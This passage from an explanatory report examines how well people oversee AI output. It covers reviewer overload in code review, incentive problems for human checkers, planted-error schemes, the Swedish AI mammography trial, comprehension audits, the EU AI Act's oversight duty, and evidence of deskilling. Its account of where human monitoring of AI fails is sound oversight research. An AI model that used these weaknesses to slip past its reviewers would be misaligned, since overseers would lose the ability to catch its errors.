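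Automated review may not reduce the load on human reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded developers may be the most likely to use AI.

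The survey gives more support to the idea that human work is moving towards judgement. In it, 71 per cent of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14 per cent disagreed. A majority also said they now put more effort into verifying that a change solves the right problem. In interviews, some reviewers said that AI made the shift possible by clearing up minor faults first. The volume of work also forced the shift and left them less time to review those higher-level concerns properly.

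### Writing code and releasing software

If people are the bottleneck, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tested this with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that suggest code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Agents that edit code alongside the developer brought the cumulative gain to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

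Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that developers with AI tools produced only about 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases than those without. The comparison isn't exact, because agents that work alone can't release software, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and any value below 1 means that output hits a ceiling unless human effort grows as well. In a standard formula with that elasticity and equal weights, output is

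(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. If both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent, lifts output to only 1.24. However much A grows after that, output never passes 1.26. The equal weights are invented, and other weights would move the ceiling but not remove it.

This is strong evidence that human effort complements today's coding tools, but weaker evidence that checking is the scarce part, because people also test, polish and work out what users want. Developers published more new apps, but total usage across four large app stores did not rise. Some of those apps may have been badly made. Others may have been sound but something nobody needed, or people may have no more time to spend on apps. Better checking would help only with the badly made ones.

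### What automated tests miss

Firms that review less by hand rely more on automated tests, which check only what somebody thought to specify. Suppose an AI changes how a bakery's website applies discounts. A test can confirm that the order total is right, but it probably won't reveal that the AI wrote a second price calculator next to the existing one, so that the next change in sales tax has to be made in two places. The code's maintainer, the person who looks after it, would send the change back.

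The coding company Cognition built a benchmark called FrontierCode around that standard. It tests whether a project's maintainer would merge the AI's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers helped create the tasks, spending about 40 hours on each, and a change scores zero if it fails any requirement they consider essential. By Cognition's figures, FrontierCode's rate of false positives, meaning bad solutions that pass, is 81 per cent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an established coding benchmark.

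In Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the AI works alone on one real problem in an open-source project. Its solution must then pass tests it hasn't seen and meet criteria the maintainer wrote, such as leaving other features intact and following the project's conventions.

The main set in version 1.1 consists of the 100 hardest problems, so a model's score on it doesn't show how often maintainers would reject its everyday work. Cognition also sells coding agents, so it has an interest in which qualities the benchmark rewards.

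The benchmark also shows how a maintainer's taste can become something closer to a test. Someone with good taste writes down what an acceptable solution to one problem looks like, and graders can then apply that list to any number of attempts. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse, because experts who check AI's work produce records that help automate their own checking. Each list takes 40 hours to write, though, and a list for one project won't necessarily suit another.

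### Three times the output

The problem extends beyond software to any institution that has to check whatever people send it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives patent offices, courts and academic journals as examples. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites research showing that when patent examiners are promoted and have fewer hours for each application, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

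Naito measures the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes to check. If that load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years (ln 2 / ln 1.3) before they fall behind. The argument does not cover fields where machines can check the work, or places such as hospitals, where the number of patients limits the number of AI diagnoses.

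More accurate AI helps, but Naito points out that failures still increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Suppose a firm triples its output while its AI halves its error rate. Its reviewers have time to read 500 changes closely. They pick these at random and catch 60 per cent of the errors in them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share with an error | 4% | 2% |
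| Errors | 40 | 60 |
| Changes that reviewers read closely | 500 | 500 |
| Errors they catch | 12 | 6 |
| Errors left | 28 | 54 |

Three times the output at half the error rate means 1.5 times as many errors. Because the reviewers have no more time than before, the number of errors left in the product nearly doubles. To keep it at the original 28, the AI's error rate would have to fall to about 1 per cent, roughly a quarter of the original rate. At half the error rate, the reviewers also find half as many errors for the same amount of work, so a firm that values them by what they catch will see less reason to employ them.

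## What makes human review of AI work effective?

Human review of AI work is most effective when reviewers have an incentive to look closely and spend their time where the AI is most likely to be wrong. That incentive weakens as AI improves, because reviewers find fewer mistakes.

### Paying people to look closely

A firm usually can't see how carefully someone checked a piece of work, so it pays for good results instead. But when an AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything gets almost the same results as one who reads every line. Keeping reviewers attentive therefore costs the firm more as the AI becomes more reliable. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

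Suppose careful review of an item costs a reviewer $1 of effort and catches 60 per cent of the AI's errors, and the firm pays a bonus for every item that turns out correct. If the AI gets 10 per cent of items wrong, careful review raises the chance of a correct result by 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 percentage points. The bonus must then be at least $1/0.06, or about $17, to be worth the reviewer's effort.

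| AI errors | Gain in correct results from careful review | Smallest bonus that repays the effort | Average bonus paid per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | $17 | $16 |
| 1% | 0.6 points | $167 | $166 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 points | $1,667 | $1,666 |

The firm pays the bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every item is correct. In the last row, it spends $1,666 to buy $1 of care, which no firm would do. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm might instead delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

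*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if reviewers are rewarded only for accuracy, the average pay needed to keep them checking carefully grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. With a fixed bonus per correct item, average pay has to rise at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Pay may grow more slowly under other accuracy-based schemes, but still without limit. Prizes for reaching a target accuracy and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers therefore don't solve the problem. Neither do random spot checks, because an item picked at random is nearly always correct.

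These results assume that pay can't fall below zero. Without that limit, a fine of $1,667 for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as well as the bonus in the last row. A careful reviewer would miss 4 errors in 10,000 items and pay about 67 cents per item in fines on average, so a wage of $1.67 per item would cover the fines and her effort. Few workers could risk fines that large, but a doctor who might lose her licence faces a comparable penalty. The paradox is therefore probably worst for low-paid checkers who have little to lose.

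Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. On a small share of items where it already knows the right answer, the firm deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer and pays her a bonus if she corrects it. She knows how often the firm does this but not where. If the firm plants errors in 5 per cent of items, careful review has a 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 per cent, chance of earning the bonus on any item. A bonus of about $33 is therefore enough to cover the $1 cost of her effort per item, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. The firm pays the bonus on only 3 per cent of items, so it spends an average of about $1 per item.

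Planted errors take up some of the reviewer's time, and they work only if she can't recognise them without checking the work. Yin and colleagues suggest that a firm could create them by altering good AI answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that look artificial. It could also reuse real AI mistakes that people corrected in the past, which look natural but are in limited supply. In simulations with polling and protein data, their method cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by about 70 to 80 per cent, partly by choosing carefully which items to send to people. The simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the theory predicts, so the results don't show how real people would behave.

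Planting errors might also help because people miss rare errors more often than common ones. If the AI is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, a reviewer sees about one error in every 1,000 items, but planting errors in 5 per cent of the items raises that to about one in 20. Planted errors let the firm measure her catch rate, which it can't see from ordinary work.

Reviewers may also relax because they think the AI is better than it is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited time among projects completed with an AI. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI lets her finish more good work. If she overrates it, she may spend so little time on each project that a better AI reduces the total. They suggest correcting workers' beliefs or charging them part of the cost of the AI, which encourages them to take on fewer projects and spend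 more time on each. A firm may have less reason to correct workers who underrate the AI, because their extra care can benefit the firm. These results are theoretical, and nobody has tested the paper's remedies on real workers.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's answer can sway even a reviewer who is trying hard, so some review processes require reviewers to record their own answer first. People defer less to an AI when they have already formed a view, but that doesn't always make them more accurate. In the trial where GPT-4 pointed out its disagreements with doctors, doctors who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first. The AI was better than the doctors at those cases, so deferring to it mostly helped them. Answering first protects people from an AI's mistakes but may also make them slower to accept its correct answers.

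Some hospitals have tried a stricter version for breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had marked it as suspicious. This worked better than two radiologists alone, but it did not reduce their reading.

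Having reviewers judge each case themselves before checking the AI's answer takes too long for much other work. If judging a case from scratch takes ten minutes and checking the AI's answer takes three, a reviewer who does both spends 13 minutes instead of three. For a 600-line program, it would be impractical for reviewers to write their own version before reviewing the AI's.

A reviewer can still decide in advance what the program should do and roughly how, but this seems to be happening less often. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 44 per cent of developers agreed that authors now discuss design with them less before submitting code, and 20 per cent disagreed. Interviewees explained that AI makes it quick to try out a design by building it. A reviewer may therefore first see the design in a finished, working program. One developer was trying to persuade colleagues to care about the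 design document more than the code.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

If an AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, a firm can send people only the cases it is unsure about. This saves time and can also leave fewer errors than having people review everything. Suppose an AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 answers, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors she sees but wrongly changes 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. If she reviews everything, about 30 errors remain, of which she missed 16 and introduced about 14. Skipping the answers the AI is confident about would lower that total if few of them are wrong, because she would introduce fewer errors and miss few extra ones.

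| What she reviews | Errors among them | Errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 40 | 24 | 14.4 | 30.4 |
| The 200 least confident, if confidence is a good guide | 30 | 18 | 2.6 | 24.6 |
| The 200 least confident, if confidence tells her nothing | 8 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 38.1 |

In the second row she catches fewer errors than if she had read everything, but she also sees far fewer correct answers that she could wrongly change. Sorting also reduces the bonus needed to make careful review worth her effort. When she reviews all 1,000 answers, the bonus per correct item has to be about $42 to repay $1 of effort. When she reviews only the 200 doubtful ones, $11 is enough, because each has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong. This supports Knowledge at Wharton's advice that firms should prefer AI that is predictably strong at some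 tasks and predictably weak at others.

The last row is a danger with language models, which can be about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Even in the second row, no human checks the ten errors that the AI is confident about.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for dividing work this way comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to that standard reading or to an AI-supported version.

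In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, an AI and radiologists shared the reading of mammograms. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score.

| AI risk score | Approximate share of mammograms | Radiologists who read each one | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
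| 1 to 7 | 70% | 1 | None |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | 1 | Shown after a first look without them |
| 10 | 10% | 2 | Shown after a first look without them |

At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and for mammograms with a score of 10 the second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment. The software flagged the 1 per cent with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. They could take any difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a mammogram alone.

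Under this plan, 900 of every 1,000 women need one reading and 100 need two, for a total of 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44.3 per cent.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening. The other cancers were found between screenings or within two years of the last one. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, so false alarms were no more common with AI.

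The improvement came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Another 1.55 per 1,000 came to light later in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared later, and that drop could be chance. A later round of screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, so those women could start treatment sooner. Other cancers may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

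The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with this AI can do at least as well as two without it. No group in the trial used the AI alone, so we can't tell from it how much the remaining radiologist added. The trial also didn't test the parts of the design separately, but the AI's scores probably mattered most. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening detects were in mammograms with a score of 10, so the second radiologist read the tenth of cases where she was by far the most likely to be useful. The radiologists also had far more experience than the novices whom wrong AI suggestions misled most in the earlier mammography experiment.

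### AI critics

Another AI can look for flaws in a piece of work before a person reviews it. Google offered this service to authors preparing papers for the 2026 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. A version of its Gemini model set up for mathematics listed possible mistakes within 24 hours. AI Central's *Fixing Science with AI* quotes Google's report on the experiment. By the time it ended, authors had opted in for more than 80 per cent of submitted papers. Of the roughly 120 who answered a survey, 97 per cent found the feedback helpful, and one said the tool had found a simple bug that made the whole proof wrong. The survey did not measure how many flaws the tool missed.

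It makes sense to send such criticism to the author, who can usually dismiss a mistaken objection faster than anyone else. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study rated moving review work back to authors and their tools among the most helpful strategies. Another was company support for reviewing, such as documenting unwritten knowledge that AI tools need.

An AI critic is riskier when it guides the person who makes the final check. Suppose an AI's work contains 100 errors and a careful reviewer working alone would catch 60. Instead, she gets a list of flaws from an AI critic and confirms 90 per cent of the real errors on it. The table uses invented numbers to show how many errors she catches in total.

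| Errors the critic finds | She also reads the rest as carefully as before | She looks only at what the critic found |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 81 | 63 |
| 30, because it shares the first AI's blind spots | 69 | 27 |

A second AI that flags possible errors, even a weak one, helps a reviewer who still reads everything. If she reads only what it flags, she catches about as many errors with a good critic as she did with none, and less than half as many with a critic that has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. The errors that remain are also ones that both AIs missed, which makes them look safer than they are.

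Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody proves it is adequate. That is a high bar, since nobody has proved that human review is adequate either. A fairer test would compare the errors left after AI review alone, human review alone, and both together.

### Making people explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI already writes at least three-quarters of the new code. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a session of up to about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, like a doctoral student defending a thesis. They may use AI to find and display documents but not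 to produce answers.

For each important aspect of the work, at least one person in the room has to be able to answer questions. They need to thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process behind it, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because experts in the field can't explain that either. If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on that work until the group can show that it understands the work. A department that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything.

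A company would audit only a sample of its work. If a quarter of all its work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5 per cent would fail, the chance drops to 58 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take 90 audits. So a modest number of audits can reveal that a company has lost track of much of its own work, but it can easily miss one badly understood project unless auditors have some idea where to look.

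Audits avoid the incentive paradox in much the same way as planted errors. Engineers fail an audit if they haven't understood the work, whether or not the AI made a mistake, so they have just as much reason to read it when the AI improves. Having to explain work unaided may also help people keep the skills they need for reviewing.

No company has tried comprehension audits yet. The main support comes from a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. There are several ways the audits could go wrong:

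- Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it.
- Staff may cram, which is why the auditors give little notice and ask unplanned follow-up questions.
- A company may blame individuals for failures that come from its own deadlines. Bodkin and colleagues would grade the group and ban any punishment of its members.

A team can also explain a design fluently and still share the AI's mistaken assumption, so passing shows that the team understands the design but not that the design is correct. The auditors need to be experts with months of access to a company's internal work. A few AI companies may be able to afford that, but an ordinary software firm probably can't.

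STOC 2027 has a simpler requirement, that every submission include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI and as good as the papers in major conferences is becoming more common.

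A video is much easier to fake than an audit, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script and no one interrupts with questions. But a video takes reviewers only a few minutes, and the author does most of the work.

Other institutions hold authors responsible without testing what they understand. Maruccia (2026) reports that a popular online repository for research papers now holds every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced. It bans authors for a year when there is clear evidence that they didn't check AI-generated text, such as a chatbot's "here is a summary" left in the paper. This punishes carelessness, but an author who deletes the chatbot's remarks can still submit a proof she doesn't understand.

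### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. Companies will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop them. As Bodkin and colleagues note, the Act doesn't clearly specify how much those people need to understand.

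The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties that the law postponed. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how companies can comply.

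Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring human oversight can do harm by giving false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will be checking it, and when it fails, the agency and the seller can avoid responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they can't control a "moral crumple zone". Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

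Much of the experimental evidence supports him, at least where an organisation places a person after the AI and asks her to approve its answers. The Swedish trial shows that oversight can pass the kind of test he wants. The hospital compared a specific division of work with its usual practice and counted the cancers missed under each. Article 14 doesn't require such a test. A bank could probably comply by appointing a trained employee with the power to overrule its credit-scoring system, even if she never used it.

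The EU's standards could narrow this gap by asking companies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch and how many correct answers they wrongly change. Companies could do this fairly easily for factual mistakes, such as a misread salary in a loan application, by planting errors for reviewers to find. Planting errors would help much less in testing how well reviewers judge the loan decision itself, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

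## Does relying on AI weaken the skills needed to judge it?

Relying on AI probably weakens some of the skills people need to judge it, though the evidence is better for people still learning a skill than for experts. The worry is older than modern AI. By the early 1980s, many factories and aircraft ran automatically much of the time, while a person watched in case something went wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought this arrangement weakened the skills that person would need to take over.

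Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that an operator who only monitors an automated process loses the ability to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. These physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

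Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators then monitoring automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

Someone who reviews AI's work is in a similar position to a pilot, except that a pilot may have seconds to react and a reviewer can usually look things up. For reviewers, losing quick physical skills matters less than losing knowledge of how things go wrong.

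People can perform worse without AI because they have lost a skill (deskilling), because they never gained it (lost skill formation), or because they still have it but are trying less hard. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from a single test score, but the remedies differ. Practice may restore a lost skill, a beginner needs proper training, and someone who is trying less hard may only need a reason to make more effort.

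### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, with nearly three-quarters of those hours in planes with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots flew well by hand, though only two said they ever switched off all the automatic flying aids to stay in practice. They did not fly the arrival and approach to the airport significantly worse without the aids than with them, and recent practice made no significant difference.

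Navigating without the computer went much worse. All 16 pilots had trained to do it, but none had kept in practice. They could still work the older radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point where a pilot must abandon a landing, and three went below the published minimum height. Only one got through the exercise without such an error.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly turning off the system that warns pilots of failures.

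| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their assigned height |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots nearly always noticed a fault, but many then kept following the faulty instrument. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the airspeed problem.

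About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow closely what the computer is doing keep their skills better, but weaker navigators may just be more distractible.

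The experiment can't show that automation caused the weaknesses, because nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did test the same people twice, in a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe. They trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Together the two studies are good evidence that the mental skills of flying fade faster than the physical ones. That is a problem for people who check machines, because checking relies on the mental skills.

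### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI weakens experts' skills. It covers 19 doctors at four clinics in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

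In roughly the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. When they used the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original rate, though after adjustment that difference could be due to chance.

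The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, and the clinics became busier during the same period. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled, to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Margondai and colleagues also relay the objection that neither the number of adenomas per patient nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. This is a good point about advanced adenomas, which stayed level, but a weaker one about the number per patient, which fell by a fifth and narrowly missed statistical significance.

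Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the drop. The doctors did only about a fifth fewer examinations without AI in the second period than in the first, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. If the AI caused the drop, it probably changed how hard they looked. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system. That would be more a loss of effort than of skill, although the paper's title uses the word "deskilling".

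A much longer study found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) compared 4,712 patients over three years at a single centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before it arrived got better, and weaker ones stayed about the same. Like the Polish study, this one was observational, but it had no sudden rush of patients.

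Adenoma detection may be the wrong thing to measure, though. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more large adenomas there. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could hold steady while the doctor paid less attention to dangerous growths.

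### Learning with AI's help

The evidence is firmer for people who use AI while learning something new, because researchers have run randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everybody then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

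The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who did not, and were not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin report the difference in scores as 17 per cent, though it is nearer 15 per cent of the total marks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

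They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
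| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. But the comparison between the top and bottom rows is suggestive. Both groups let the AI write the code, and those who then asked it questions about that code spent four or five more minutes and scored more than twice as high. Those who had the AI do the checking did worst on both learning and speed.

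The experiment was also limited because it covered only one package, the test came immediately, and participants were told to work as fast as they could, which rewards shortcuts. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with newer AI agents, because people can delegate to them without stopping to work out a question.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and others with roughly 1,000 high-school pupils, some of whom had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those pupils did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI.

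The trial also tested a tutoring version, which supported pupils' own work instead of giving unrestricted help. This version largely prevented the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), so the harm seems to depend on how the AI helps. But preventing the harm doesn't show that the tutoring version taught pupils better than ordinary practice would.

In both experiments, the people who used AI fell behind those who had to work things out for themselves. But the programmers had never used Trio and the pupils were still learning the mathematics, so neither experiment shows anyone losing a skill they already had.

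### Trying less hard

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants could use GPT-5, which already had the answers, on a set of problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. The other participants worked alone throughout. Everyone could skip problems, which made their effort easier to see, and nobody lost money for skipping or answering wrongly.

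The table shows results on the last three problems. Subtracting the solved and skipped problems from the total gives the wrong answers.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | Had used AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Worked alone | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, improved design | Had used AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Worked alone | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading comprehension | Had used AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
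| | Worked alone | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the study. The improved design screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

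In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap and extra wrong answers for the rest. Wrong answers can come from carelessness too, and people are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. So the gap seems to come mostly from reduced effort, and partly from the control group's practice on a dozen more problems by themselves. The stakes were also very low, and a reviewer who could lose her job over a missed error has more reason to persist.

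In the improved experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. People again chose their own approach, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though they had scored about equally well before the AI became available.

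Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, wrote that people in his field were losing both "the ability and the will" to take responsibility for AI-driven research, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

### Does judging suffer when doing stops?

Most of these studies tested whether people could do a task themselves, but a reviewer has to tell whether another person or an AI has done it badly. There is little difference between these skills for a doctor looking for adenomas, since the task is itself a judgement about what is on the screen. In other work a person can have one skill without the other, and an editor may spot a dull chapter in a novel she could never have written.

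The closest evidence comes from tests of finding faults, in which some checking skills held up better than others. Using AI lowered the programmers' quiz scores most on finding errors in code and least on reading it. When instruments failed without an alarm in a simulator, the pilots noticed that something was wrong but often didn't cross-check or respond well. A reviewer who no longer does the work may therefore still sense that a piece of it is off but struggle to say what is wrong or how to fix it. This is a guess from two small studies, and the programmers had never learned the skill in the first place.

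*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes testing people without AI after they have used it to check work, to see whether they have become better or worse at checking alone. It describes one experiment that followed people for several weeks. They were more accurate with AI, but they started later sessions no more accurate than before, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined over the weeks. Boredom could also explain this decline.

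In some fields, experience at doing a task seems to help people check it. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating despite a wrong AI suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But seniority did not help journal editors recognise which ideas leading journals had published. Practice may build judgement only where people find out whether they were right. If so, radiologists who stopped reading scans would lose more of their judgement than editors who stopped writing papers.

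A more direct test would have reviewers with similar training do the underlying work for a year, half with AI and half without. Both groups would then review the same AI output with planted errors. The difference in their catch rates would show how much doing the work themselves affects reviewers' ability to check it.

### Which losses matter

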